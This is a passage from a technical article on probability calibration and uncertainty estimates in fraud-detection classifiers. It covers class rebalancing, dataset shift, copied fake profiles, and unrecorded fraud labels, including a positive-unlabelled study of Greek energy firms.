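The two percentages exactly match changes in the published standard deviations. Salem and colleagues describe these standard deviations as "across-case" figures, which measure how much scores differ between claims of the same class, not how much the draws differ for one claim. If every network gave one genuine claim 0.10 and another 0.90, the standard deviation between claims would be large even though the networks agreed about both.

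Both kinds of spread tend to grow as scores move towards 0.5, for the same reason that Hirnschall's intervals were wider there. At a score of p, a small change in z changes the score by about p(1 − p) times that amount.

If a claim has a 6% chance of being fraudulent and its draws of z vary by 1 in either direction, its scores run from 0.02 to 0.15. Full balancing adds 2.75 (the logarithm of 15.7) to z, so the scores then run from 0.27 to 0.73. That range is 3.7 times as wide, though the networks' values of z differ by as much as before.

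Dividing each published standard deviation by m(1 − m), where m is the average score, roughly removes this effect. The table shows the results for the two ends of the reported range, both of which come from training with copied frauds.

| | Ensemble, fraudulent claims | Combination, genuine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, before and after | 0.150, 0.278 | 0.054, 0.232 |
| Standard deviation, before and after | 0.129, 0.213 | 0.069, 0.275 |
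| Reported increase | 65% | 299% |
| Increase after dividing by m(1 − m) | 5% | 14% |

Across all 12 comparisons in the published figures, the adjusted change ranges from a 9% fall to a 38% rise. The adjustment is approximate because the scores vary too much for the slope to stay constant, but most of the reported increase appears to come from the higher scores.

Copied frauds also distort a posterior in the other direction, because Bayes' rule treats every copy as a new observation. Suppose an insurer starts from a flat prior and has seen one fraud and 15 genuine claims of some type. The posterior for the fraud rate has a mean of 11% and a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If the insurer enters the fraud 15 times, the mean rises to 50% and the standard deviation to 9 points, so the estimate looks less certain. But the standard deviation of z falls from 0.84 to 0.36. The wider spread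 of the probabilities hides the insurer's false confidence in a fraud rate that is far too high.

### Does uncertainty now point to mistakes?

As a second kind of evidence for self-awareness, Salem and colleagues plotted each insurance claim's score against its uncertainty, separately for right and wrong predictions. With the original data, the two groups overlapped almost completely. After rebalancing, the wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than the right ones, most clearly for the combined method with SMOTE.

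The higher scores after rebalancing could also produce this pattern. With the original data, nearly all scores are well below 0.5, so uncertainty rises with the score. Missed frauds have low scores, so they look certain, while the claims that most warrant an alarm look the most uncertain. Rebalancing spreads the scores over the whole range. Uncertainty then peaks at middle scores, where mistakes are also most common if the decision threshold is there.

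The change may still be convenient, since an investigator could now use uncertainty to find doubtful predictions. But the distance between the score and the threshold might have identified the same predictions in the original data. To show that the networks' uncertainty had become a better indicator of mistakes, Salem and colleagues would need to compare the uncertainty of right and wrong predictions with the same average score.

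Salem and colleagues also used the uncertainty confusion matrix from the earlier card-payment experiment, with limits for "uncertain" between 0.1 and 0.5. When uncertainty rises across all predictions, more of them exceed any fixed limit, and more mistakes are marked as uncertain for that reason alone. The share of uncertain predictions that were wrong remained moderate for all the methods, and Salem and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the marks alone.

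### One claim, three predictions

The paper illustrates its argument with a single fraudulent claim, scored by dropout networks trained on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average score | Standard deviation of the draws | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 0.046 | 0.055 | Wrong and overconfident |
| With copied frauds | 0.273 | 0.343 | Wrong but aware of its uncertainty |
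| With SMOTE frauds | 0.748 | 0.177 | Right and confident |

If the score is calibrated, 46 of every 1,000 claims scored 0.046 are frauds, so picking out one of them afterwards doesn't show that the score was a confident mistake. The SMOTE network gave this fraud a high score, but it also raised the average score of genuine claims from 0.055 to 0.152. An example chosen from the genuine claims could have made SMOTE look overconfident instead.

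The standard deviations have the same problem as before. The spread grew by a factor of 6.3, but moving the average from 0.046 to 0.273 would by itself multiply it by about 4.5. The draws behind the supposedly confident SMOTE prediction also vary three times as much as those behind the original one.

### The threshold and the test set

Salem and colleagues set each model's threshold where accuracy, sensitivity (the share of frauds caught) and specificity (the share of genuine claims passed) were closest together, instead of fixing it at 0.5. Since 94% of the claims are genuine, accuracy is almost the same as specificity, so the rule effectively makes sensitivity and specificity equal. It ignores costs. If sensitivity and specificity were both 75%, for example, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

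According to the paper, the researchers chose this threshold using test-set results and then reported performance on the same claims. This makes the results too favourable, though probably only slightly, because only one number was tuned. The single split between training and test claims is a bigger limitation. With 277 frauds in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points, and a different split would also change the trained networks. Small differences between the nine combinations could easily be due to chance.

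According to the paper's abstract, the ensemble is better calibrated. After rebalancing, its average score was closer to the fraud rate than the others', though still twice that rate. But according to the results section, a formal calibration analysis is needed to check that the uncertainty estimates reflect reliability and don't just rank predictions. A reliability diagram for each of the nine combinations would have been a good start.

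In PeerJ's *Review History*, none of the three reviewers asked about calibration or the choice of threshold on test data. One asked for a more detailed ablation study to isolate each component's effect. The paper's final version describes its nine combinations as an ablation study and leaves tests of ensemble size and the number of dropout runs to future work.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have studied rebalancing more thoroughly, because doctors often use the predicted probability itself. van den Goorbergh and colleagues predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. They trained logistic regression on the original data and after undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 every time. The model trained on the original data gave probabilities that were right on average,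 but all three rebalancing methods made the predicted odds of cancer about four times too high, close to the factor of 4.2 that full balancing should produce. Acting on those probabilities would have sent too many women for specialist surgery.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the test with logistic regression and five other algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines. They simulated 18 scenarios 2,000 times each. Their recalibration method shifted z by the same amount for every prediction. This corrects the average but does not fix scores that are too extreme or too cautious, which is why recalibration sometimes fails. As exceptions to the general pattern, random forests trained on copied cases often stayed well calibrated in the simulations, though not on real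 intensive-care data, and rebalancing slightly improved how well random forests and support vector machines ranked cases when only 2% were positive.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a formula that undoes the distortion caused by random over- or undersampling. The corrected models were much better calibrated and had the same AUC.

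None of these three studies focused on neural networks. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) included one in its tests on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The network predicted diabetes among 253,680 people, 13.9% of whom had the disease. Its Brier score worsened from 0.098 to 0.173 with copied cases and to 0.160 with SMOTE. Both scores were worse than the 0.120 that would have resulted from giving everyone a probability of 13.9%. The network's AUC fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.82 and 0.80 respectively. Across all the datasets, rebalancing did not consistently improve ranking.

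### Moving the threshold instead

Rebalancing helps a classifier catch more rare cases if the threshold stays at 0.5. In the insurance data, the combined method gave fraudulent claims an average score of 0.13 before rebalancing and just over 0.50 after, so many more would have passed the 0.5 threshold.

Lowering the threshold has a similar effect to rebalancing. If balancing multiplies the odds by 15.7 and changes nothing else, a threshold of 0.50 after balancing selects the same claims as a threshold of 0.06 before it. In the ovarian cancer data, for example, van den Goorbergh and colleagues' original model found 31% of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of benign ones at a threshold of 0.50. They then tried a threshold of 0.19, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, and compared it with rebalancing at a threshold of 0.50. Both approaches found 69% to 75% of malignant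 tumours and cleared 74% to 78% of benign ones, but only lowering the threshold left the probabilities intact.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested balancing on 73 datasets with seven kinds of classifier. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, balancing improved the F1 score for all seven classifiers. When they chose the threshold on separate validation data, balancing helped only support vector machines and small neural networks. The support vector machines produced no probabilities, so there was no threshold to adjust. The small networks did considerably better with SMOTE than with a tuned threshold alone.

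That exception matters here because Salem and colleagues also used small networks. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) tested a network with the same hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, on 45 tasks. Tuning the threshold raised its F1 score by 0.035 on average, while SMOTE and a tuned threshold together raised it by 0.170. For logistic regression, the combination added only 0.005. Thirty of the tasks were synthetic and the rest came from three sources, so the size of the gain may not carry over to insurance claims. Still, the result suggests that extra fraud examples can sometimes help a small network learn distinctions it would otherwise miss.

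A larger network or a different classifier might learn them without the extra frauds. On the European card payments, Musayev's best F1 score was 0.861, from a random forest with no rebalancing and the default threshold. The small network reached 0.820 with SMOTE, but only with an average threshold of 0.984.

It is still unclear whether rebalancing improves the ranking of the insurance claims. Salem and colleagues compared sensitivity at the same threshold before and after rebalancing, which doesn't separate any improvement in the ranking from the general rise in scores. A fairer test would set each model's threshold on validation claims so that every model flags the same share of genuine claims, and then count the frauds each one catches in the test set. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue, rebalancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves the ranking.

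## Does uncertainty rise when fraud is unlike the training data?

In the tests so far, classifiers usually had to find frauds from the same source as those they had learned from. But real fraudsters change their methods, and a common argument for predictive distributions is that they give a warning when this happens. Past payments don't constrain the scores for a new kind of fraud, so the draws should be widely spread. Grefsrud and colleagues call such warnings one of the main selling points of methods that estimate uncertainty.

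The argument works only if new fraud looks unusual in the features the classifier receives and the draws disagree about unusual payments. Experiments on synthetic data, images, advertising records and fake online profiles show that both conditions can fail, though none of them used payment data.

### Six methods tested against known probabilities

Grefsrud and colleagues scattered points of two classes around a centre. The classes differed only in their points' distances from the centre, which averaged 10 and 18 in one dataset and 6 and 12 in a second. The classes overlapped so much that even someone who knew the true probabilities would have classified only about 74% of the points correctly.

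The researchers asked whether the predicted probabilities were calibrated, whether the spread shrank as the training data grew from 250 to 10,000 points, and whether it widened away from those data. To test the last of these, they placed test points at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, where there were almost no training points. A method that treats every probability as equally plausible when it has no evidence would give these points a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

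Two of the six methods were an ensemble of 20 networks and Monte Carlo dropout. A third, conflictual loss, pushes half of an ensemble towards one class and half towards the other, so the networks disagree unless the data outweigh that push. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a distribution over probabilities directly. The other two use no neural network. A Gaussian process relies on nearby training points and returns to its prior far from them, and a Dirichlet process mixture estimates how common each combination of features and class is.

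All six were reasonably well calibrated on familiar points. The table shows how they did on the other two questions.

| Method | Spread on familiar points as the data grew | Probability far from the data | Spread far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Fell or stayed level | Near 0 or 1 | Near 0, with one erratic exception |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | Fell or stayed level | Near 0 or 1 | Near 0 |
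| Monte Carlo dropout | Fell or stayed level | Near 0 or 1 | Near 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | Rose | Near 0 or 1 in one dataset, erratic around 0.9 in the other | Mostly near 0 |
| Gaussian process | Fell or stayed level | About 0.5 | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Fell or stayed level | About 0.5 with little data, moving towards 1 with more | High |

An extreme probability far from the training data can still be correct. In the outer part of the second dataset, the networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly, while the two other methods stayed too close to 0.5. But the networks had hardly any evidence there, and their probabilities were accurate only because the true probability happened to continue in the direction they extrapolated.

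A third dataset removed this coincidence by giving both classes the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, dropout and both kinds of ensemble gave probabilities that varied widely with the training settings and the direction from the centre. Evidential deep learning could give the correct 0.5, but with a spread near zero. The Gaussian process also stayed near 0.5, but its spread shrank towards zero everywhere as the data grew. Only the Dirichlet process mixture gave a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The Gaussian process and the mixture both handled larger samples of this dataset poorly, so the tests of these two methods could use no more than 2,000 training points.

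Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three datasets. Still, the problem had only two features, and a bank that uses hundreds has no obvious reason to expect better behaviour.

### Why networks agree where they have no data

Most of the networks in this experiment used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Far enough out in any direction, the input stays in a single region, so z, the output before the sigmoid, changes linearly with distance. Unless the slope is zero, z keeps growing in magnitude, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability near 0 or 1.

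Suppose five networks learned z = b(r − 10), where r is the distance from the centre and the slope b is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 or 0.30. At a distance of 15, their scores range from 0.62 to 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.07. At a distance of 100, the standard deviation of z has grown from 0.35 to 6.4, but every score is above 0.9998 because the sigmoid maps large values of z to nearly 1. A bank could therefore check the spread of z as well as the spread of the scores.

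If some slopes were positive and others negative, the scores would split between 0 and 1, and the disagreement would show in the scores. But networks trained on the same data often get slopes with the same sign, since the same class dominates at the edge of the data. In the main experiments, the ensemble's outputs diverged in only one case, with 5,000 training points from the first dataset.

Changing the networks did not reliably solve the problem. Grefsrud and colleagues varied the network size, learning rate and other settings, but most of the settings that produced a wide spread far from the data also produced networks that did worse on familiar points. Replacing the ReLUs with units with bounded output kept the probabilities at around 0.8 instead of 1. The spread of both ensembles then grew with distance from the data in the second dataset, at least with 1,000 or more training points,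 but not in the first.

### Calibration under dataset shift

Unfamiliar payments can still resemble past ones. For example, when a shop changes its checkout or a payment company enters a new country, many features may change slightly at once. Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods under such shifts in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They distorted images in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and tested text classifiers on topics missing from the training data. Every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the shift grew. Ensembles of ten networks remained the most reliable overall. Most methods trained on handwritten digits still made confident predictions on images that contained no digits.

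Their closest test to fraud detection used 37 million records of online advertisements, with 13 numerical features and 26 categories per record. The task was to predict whether someone would click, which happened about a quarter of the time. The researchers simulated a shift by giving each category a set probability of being replaced by a random one. Ensembles had the best AUC and Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random.

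Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which divides z by a number fitted to held-out cases. It worked well on familiar data, but on the shifted advertising records its Brier score was worse than the uncorrected network's. The calibration curves recommended earlier for card payments have the same limitation, because they correct scores only for the period the held-out labels came from. A bank has to refit them as new labels arrive, and until then it can't assume that last year's curve fits a new kind of payment.

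### A better posterior with worse predictions

Dropout and ensembles only approximate a posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested whether better sampling would help. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set at every step and included the accept-or-reject decision that faster versions leave out. They used 512 specialised processors. For one set of small photographs, drawing 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

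On photographs similar to the training data, the average of these draws was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks and had a better log loss. On distorted versions of the same photographs, it was the least accurate of the five methods tested, and at high levels of distortion even a single ordinary network did better. The results for expected calibration error (ECE) were mixed.

These draws were still not a perfect sample of the posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that the three chains that produced them differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some distortions. One chain was less robust than the other two on every distortion, which suggests that the chains explored different parts of the posterior.

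Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proposed an explanation. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights that multiply these pixels never affect the output during training, so the data carry no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. When a distorted image has a bright corner, each draw from the posterior multiplies that brightness by a random weight, which adds noise to the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks these weights to zero, so the network ignores the corner.

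A bank's data could contain a similar column. Suppose a new instalment service has a feature that is 1 for payments using it and 0 for all others, and the training data contain no such payments. If the classifier ignored the service, a new payment using it would have z = −4, a score of 0.018. With a prior standard deviation of 2, five draws of the unused weight might be −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. The scores run from 0.001 to 0.27, with a mean of 0.068. Under the costs assumed earlier, that mean is just high enough to make review cheaper than approval.

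The wider spread is useful if fraudsters are exploiting the new service, because it warns the bank. But if a software fault has filled the column with meaningless numbers, the draws turn an otherwise harmless error into wrong scores. An ensemble trained with a penalty on large weights would avoid the wrong scores but also miss the warning, because every network would have a weight close to zero for the column. Without the penalty, each network would keep its random starting weight for the column, so their scores could differ.

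The problem also affects features that always vary together. If the total price always equals goods plus delivery in the training data, adding any number c to the weight on the total and subtracting c from the other two weights changes no output, so the data cannot determine c. If a later system leaves a €10 discount out of one column, the sum entering each unit changes by 10c, and c differs from draw to draw. Izmailov and colleagues found that a prior with little variance in such directions made the networks more robust.

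Despite their lower accuracy under shift, the sampled networks recognised unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the ensemble did. Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of the average prediction to pick out images from two other datasets and obtained AUCs of 0.857 and 0.881, compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble. A specialised detector reached 0.882 and 0.991. *Trust Issues* (2020) examined medical tables, which resemble payment data more closely than photographs do, and concluded that uncertainty estimation does not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in such data.

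Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it flagged 80% of a new type of fraud and only 1% of genuine payments. If 20 of a day's 200,000 payments were frauds of this type, it would catch 16 of them and flag about 2,000 genuine payments. Genuine payments can also be unfamiliar, as with new customers, new shops and holiday purchases.

### Fake profiles that copy real users

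Some fraudsters try to look familiar. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) studied fake user profiles that promote products in recommender systems, which suggest films or goods. They used film ratings from MovieLens, musical instrument ratings from Amazon, and DVD ratings from the site Ciao.

A program called LightGCN turned each profile into 64 numbers based on which items the user had rated. The researchers then fitted these numbers with a Bayesian classifier, which is essentially a logistic regression with a distribution over its weights. The classifier detected simple invented profiles almost perfectly on two of the three datasets. In the hardest test, each fake profile copied everything a real user had rated and added one to three products to promote.

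The table compares the classifier with a simple check on the original lists of rated items. The first row comes from the hardest test, which also included GAN-generated profiles. The other rows use one common setup without GAN-generated profiles.

| Dataset | Classifier's AUC, simple fakes | Classifier's AUC, copied profiles | Classifier's ECE, copied profiles | Similarity check's AUC, copied profiles |
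|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, hardest test | 1.000 | 0.494 | 0.374 | 0.974 |
| MovieLens, common recipe | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.326 | 0.924 |
| Musical instruments | 0.990 | 0.805 | 0.263 | 0.940 |
| Ciao DVDs | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.187 | 0.942 |

The AUC of 0.494 (95% interval 0.440 to 0.549) is no better than guessing. Performance fell much less on the other two datasets, and neither the number of products nor the number of ratings per user explains the difference.

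Swarup and colleagues describe the classifier as confidently wrong at this point. Its log loss suggests that its scores were mostly too high. About 5% of the test profiles were fake, so assigning every profile a 5% probability would have produced a log loss of 0.19. The classifier's log loss was 0.68, close to the 0.69 that results from scoring every profile at 0.50. An average score of 0.42, for example, would be enough to produce an ECE of 0.37. Either way, the probabilities were useless for deciding which profiles to investigate.

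The classifier's own measure of confidence gave no clear warning either. One version of the classifier estimated a number that set how strongly differences between profiles should affect the probabilities. This number averaged 0.33 and 0.39 on the two easiest attacks, which the classifier detected almost perfectly, and 0.69 on a harder attack that it could still detect. On the copied profiles it was 0.55. Treating low values as a sign of trouble would therefore have flagged the easiest attacks first.

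### When the inputs leave out the difference

Swarup and colleagues prove that no classifier, however complex, can recover a distinction that its inputs leave out. Let s(x) be the part of a profile x that the program uses to produce its 64 numbers. For LightGCN, this covers which items a user rated but not the ratings themselves. Suppose that s(x) has the same distribution for fake and real profiles. The 64 numbers depend only on s(x), so they also have the same distribution in both groups, and so does any score computed from them. A fake profile is then as likely to score above a real one as below it:

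AUC = P(fake scores higher) + ½ P(tie) = 0.5

Adding networks, draws or a calibration curve does not change this result, because each of them uses the same inputs.

The copied profiles met the condition only approximately, since they also contained the promoted products. When LightGCN produces the 64 numbers, it mixes each profile with those of users who rated the same items. In the hardest MovieLens test, removing this mixing preserved more of the difference between the fakes and the users they had copied. The average distance between them rose from 1.98 to 3.09, and the AUC was 0.632. On the Ciao data, however, removing the mixing lowered the AUC for copied profiles from about 0.85 to 0.76.

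The simple check used no learned parameters. For each profile, it recorded the highest Jaccard similarity to any other profile, which is the number of items the two share divided by the number that appear in either. A fake that copies all 50 films in a profile and adds two others has a similarity of 50/52, or 0.96, to the original, far higher than two independent users would normally have.

The similarity check flags the real user as well as the copy, because each closely resembles the other. Its average precision, a summary of the ranking much like PR-AUC, was therefore only 0.50 to 0.57. Excluding the copied real users from the test raised it to at least 0.994, but an investigator would not know in advance which of two near-identical profiles was real. On mixtures of simple invented profiles, the check had an AUC of 0.34 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing, so it can supplement the classifier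 but not replace it.

The proof applies to payments, even though the data do not. Suppose a thief takes over a customer's account and makes purchases of the usual size, at the usual shops and times of day. If the classifier receives only the amount, the shop and the hour, each payment has the same features as thousands of genuine ones, so every draw gives it a low score and the spread is narrow. More labels of the same kind would make the draws agree more closely on the low fraud rate for such payments. A new feature, such as the device used, could separate the thief from the customer.

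### Testing the spread itself

Ordinary calibration tests only the predictive mean. In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a stricter condition, epistemic calibration, which requires the share of positives among all cases with the same predictive distribution to equal the mean of that distribution. In the fraud example, 30% of payments with payment A's five scores should be fraudulent, and so should 30% of those with payment B's. A classifier could be calibrated over the two groups together but fail this test, for example if the groups were the same size and the shares were 20% and 40%.

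Hoarau also expresses the condition through the variance. If q is the actual share of fraud in such a group, m the mean of the draws and v their variance, then

average of (q − draw)² = (q − m)² + v

The condition holds when the left side equals v, that is, when the draws are as far from the true rate as their own disagreement implies. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) groups cases with similar sets of draws, takes the gap between the two sides in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

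EECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |average of (share of fraud − each network's average score)² − average variance of the draws|

The variance appears on both sides and cancels, so the gap is always (q − m)², the squared error of the mean. If half of the payments like B were fraudulent, the gap would be (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04, and the same holds for payment A. The test therefore checks the mean separately for each pattern of draws, which is useful, but it doesn't check whether the spread is the right size. If a bank with a calibrated mean replaced every set of draws with five copies of that mean, the spread would be zero and the EECE would still be zero.

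The measure also needs more frauds than most banks have. In a test on simulated data with 10,000 cases, Hoarau got the best estimates with around 200 groups. At the European dataset's fraud rate of 0.17%, 10,000 payments would include only 17 frauds, so most groups would have none. Because of squaring, errors in small probabilities also barely affect the measure, as with the Brier score.

Hoarau applied the EECE to images of digits and small photographs. Dropout did well on the photographs, while a random forest had the largest error among the methods that suit the measure. Dropout's good result does not conflict with its failure far from the training data in the experiment by Grefsrud and colleagues, because Hoarau's test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

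To test whether the spread is the right size, a bank has to measure how much its scores change as it gets new labels. If the draws represent its uncertainty correctly, the average squared change in scores across many kinds of payment should be close to the average variance of the original draws, once the bank has enough new labels for each kind. The typical change should be about 0.33 for payments with draws like B's and about 0.014 for payments like A. If scores with a narrow spread often change a lot, the original spread was too small.

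A bank can also simulate a new kind of fraud by removing every known case of one type, such as account takeovers, from the training data. It then retrains the networks and scores the removed cases. The spread of the draws should be wider for these cases than for familiar payments with the same mean, and it should narrow as the bank returns the cases to the training data a few at a time. Running a simple similarity check on the same payments would show whether the draws detect anything that a comparison with past payments misses.

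## Fraud that was never labelled

To check whether scores are calibrated, an analyst has to know which payments were fraudulent, but a bank that uses a classifier has only its own records. Labels arrive late, unreported frauds stay recorded as genuine payments, and the bank never finds out whether a payment it blocked would have turned out to be fraudulent.

Two papers from September 2026 try to extract more information from such records. One estimates how many frauds an authority has missed, but in simulations its 80% intervals contained the true share in only 2% to 87% of runs. The other converts membership of a suspicious group into a probability of fraud, but assumes the recorded labels are correct.

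### Late, missing and selective labels

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long one real system took to block a card after its first fraud. The system blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. If 100 cards have their first fraud on Monday and the bank counts the blocked cards on Tuesday, it finds about 30. Treating the other 70 as genuine would make the classifier's scores look more than three times too high.

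*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two effects of delayed labels. If neither the model nor the outcome affects which labels arrive and when, an estimate from the labelled cases is only out of date. If either does, the estimate is biased. Estimates for fraud are usually biased in this way, because customers phone the bank about payments they didn't make but not about those they did.

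Investigators check only a few alerts, so the labels for most other transactions depend on customers noticing fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely look at their card statements. At Worldline, Carcillo and colleagues combined two classifiers, one trained on investigators' recent findings and the other on labels that arrive later. This lets the system react to new fraud sooner, but it doesn't label fraud that nobody reports.

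Legitimate payments can also be mislabelled as fraud when a bank blocks them. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, its next classifier will learn that the previous one was right every time it blocked a payment. If the bank leaves blocked payments out of the training data, it loses most of its evidence about payments with the highest scores.

### Ten per cent fraud, seven per cent in the records

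Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar payments are fraudulent but the bank discovers only 70. A model that fits the records perfectly gives such payments a score of 7%, although the true rate is 10%. On a reliability diagram drawn from the same records, the 7% looks perfectly calibrated. A model that correctly gave 10% would appear to overestimate fraud by nearly half.

The posterior's spread does not include the gap between recorded and actual fraud. With a flat prior, these records give a fraud rate of 7.1% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. With 100,000 payments and 7,000 recorded frauds, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 points, so the bank becomes more confident in a rate that is still wrong. Draws of a network's weights all have the same error, as they did after undersampling.

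If η is the share of frauds that go unrecorded, the records show only the product

recorded fraud rate = (1 − η) × true fraud rate

| True fraud rate | Share of frauds discovered | Recorded fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 7% |
| 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 14% | 50% | 7% |
| 35% | 20% | 7% |

Collecting more records of the same kind cannot distinguish these rows. If the bank misses the same share of every kind of fraud, its scores are too low but in the right order. If the share varies, the order can also be wrong. For example, if the bank discovers 90% of the fraud among payments with a 10% fraud rate, and 50% among payments with a 15% fraud rate, the recorded rates are 9% and 7.5%. The first group then scores higher even though its true fraud rate is lower.

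The problem is worse for recent payments. Jie Deng proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that, without further assumptions, a bank's current data cannot rule out that all the payments it has just approved automatically are fraudulent, or that none are. To bound the current risk, the bank must assume something about how unseen outcomes relate to those it has seen.

### Estimating hidden fraud among Greek energy firms

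*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes such an assumption explicit. It covers 550 firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market, all of which the tax authority had prioritised for inspection in 2023. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37 of the firms. The other 513 had either passed an inspection or never had one.

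Positive-unlabelled learning treats the 37 as certain and the 513 as a mixture of honest firms and hidden fraud. If p is a firm's true probability of fraud, the model is

chance of a fraud label = (1 − η)p

chance of no label = 1 − (1 − η)p

An unlabelled case is then a hidden fraud with probability ηp / (1 − (1 − η)p). In the example of 1,000 payments, 30 of the 930 unlabelled payments are hidden frauds, so the probability is 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%.

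To calculate p, the model adds up evidence on the scale of z and applies the sigmoid. Some evidence comes from 13 features, which cover prices, commercial activity and alerts from an electronic monitoring system. The rest comes from three networks of links between firms. The nature of these links is confidential. Networks are useful because a firm can falsify the figures it reports more easily than its business relationships. Each source has its own Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives similar or closely linked firms similar values. A sampler draws these functions together with η, so the result includes a distribution for every firm's risk and for the number of hidden frauds.

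Adding evidence to z multiplies the odds. The most suspicious unlabelled firm had ordinary-looking reported figures, which scored 0.38 on a scale where 0.50 is neutral. Its scores from the three networks were 0.92, 0.91 and 0.47. Converting all four scores to odds and multiplying them by the baseline odds of 0.028 gives about 1.6 to 1, or 62%. The published probability is 72% because it is averaged over the draws, whereas this calculation combines scores that were already averaged.

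### Which frauds get labels

The model assumes that every fraud has the same chance of getting a label, however obvious it is. This assumption is not enough to determine η, as the table of fraud rates showed. Bourazas and colleagues therefore add an anchor condition, which requires some recognisable group of firms to be almost certainly fraudulent. If all the firms in that group are frauds and 63% have labels, then η is 37%. If the group's true fraud rate could be as low as 90%, η could be anywhere from 30% to 37%. Without the anchor, η could be between zero and 37%.

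The anchor cannot be checked against the labels. In every posterior draw, at least one Greek firm had a fraud probability above 99%, but the model that produced those probabilities relies on the anchor.

The prior for η had a mean of 24% and gave values above 50% a 5% probability. It reflected the tax authority's view that inspections detect violations more often than they miss them. Given the data, the model estimated that 14% of frauds had no label, with a 90% interval from 3% to 28%. It estimated the number of hidden frauds at about five, with an 80% interval from zero to eight. These figures apply only to firms already chosen for inspection.

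Bourazas and colleagues also fitted a version whose prior left out broad trends in each source of evidence. This changed the ranking of unlabelled firms much less than it changed the estimated number of hidden frauds, which fell from 5.3 to 3.2. Five of the six most suspicious unlabelled firms stayed the same.

Better evidence also supports the ranking. When the researchers removed the label from one known fraud at a time and refitted the model, it ranked the firm among the top 37 unlabelled ones in 95% of cases. The average AUC was 0.974, compared with 0.975 for a version that treated all unlabelled firms as honest. The tax authority had separately reinspected two of the six most suspicious firms and confirmed violations at both. It selected the other four for inspection.

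### How often the intervals were right

Only simulations can test the estimate of η, because nobody knows its true value for the Greek firms. Bourazas and colleagues generated 100 datasets for each of several scenarios. Each dataset had 400 cases and 45 frauds, of which 30 were labelled and 15 were not, so the true η was 33%.

| Scenario | Estimated η | 80% intervals that contained the true η | Estimated hidden frauds | AUC for all frauds |
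|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns, labels at random | 21% | 87% | 8.0 | 0.939 |
| Complex patterns, labels at random | 19% | 47% | 7.0 | 0.948 |
| Complex patterns, obvious frauds more likely to have labels | 13% | 2% | 4.5 | 0.906 |

Even the 87% is weak evidence that the model can learn η, because the prior alone gives an 80% interval from about 7% to 43%, which contains the true value. In the second scenario, the labelling assumption was correct, but the intervals still missed the true value more than half the time.

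The third scenario is probably closest to tax inspections, which tend to find the more conspicuous frauds. When most obvious frauds have labels, the model estimates that few frauds go unrecorded, because the data don't show that the missing ones look like honest firms. The AUC for hidden frauds alone also fell, from 0.854 to 0.721. Without the network it fell to 0.578, little better than guessing, because the simulated labelling depended only on the ordinary features.

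A separate test used 100 smaller datasets, again with a true η of 33%, to see how much the prior matters. With the standard prior, the average estimate was 22% and the average 80% interval ran from 7% to 34%. The estimate ranged from 17% to 25% when only the prior for η was changed, and from 15% to 29% when all the priors were made narrower or wider together. An authority could use this model to decide whom to inspect next, but an estimate of "about five hidden frauds" partly reflects what the authority already believed.

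### When a suspicious state is half genuine

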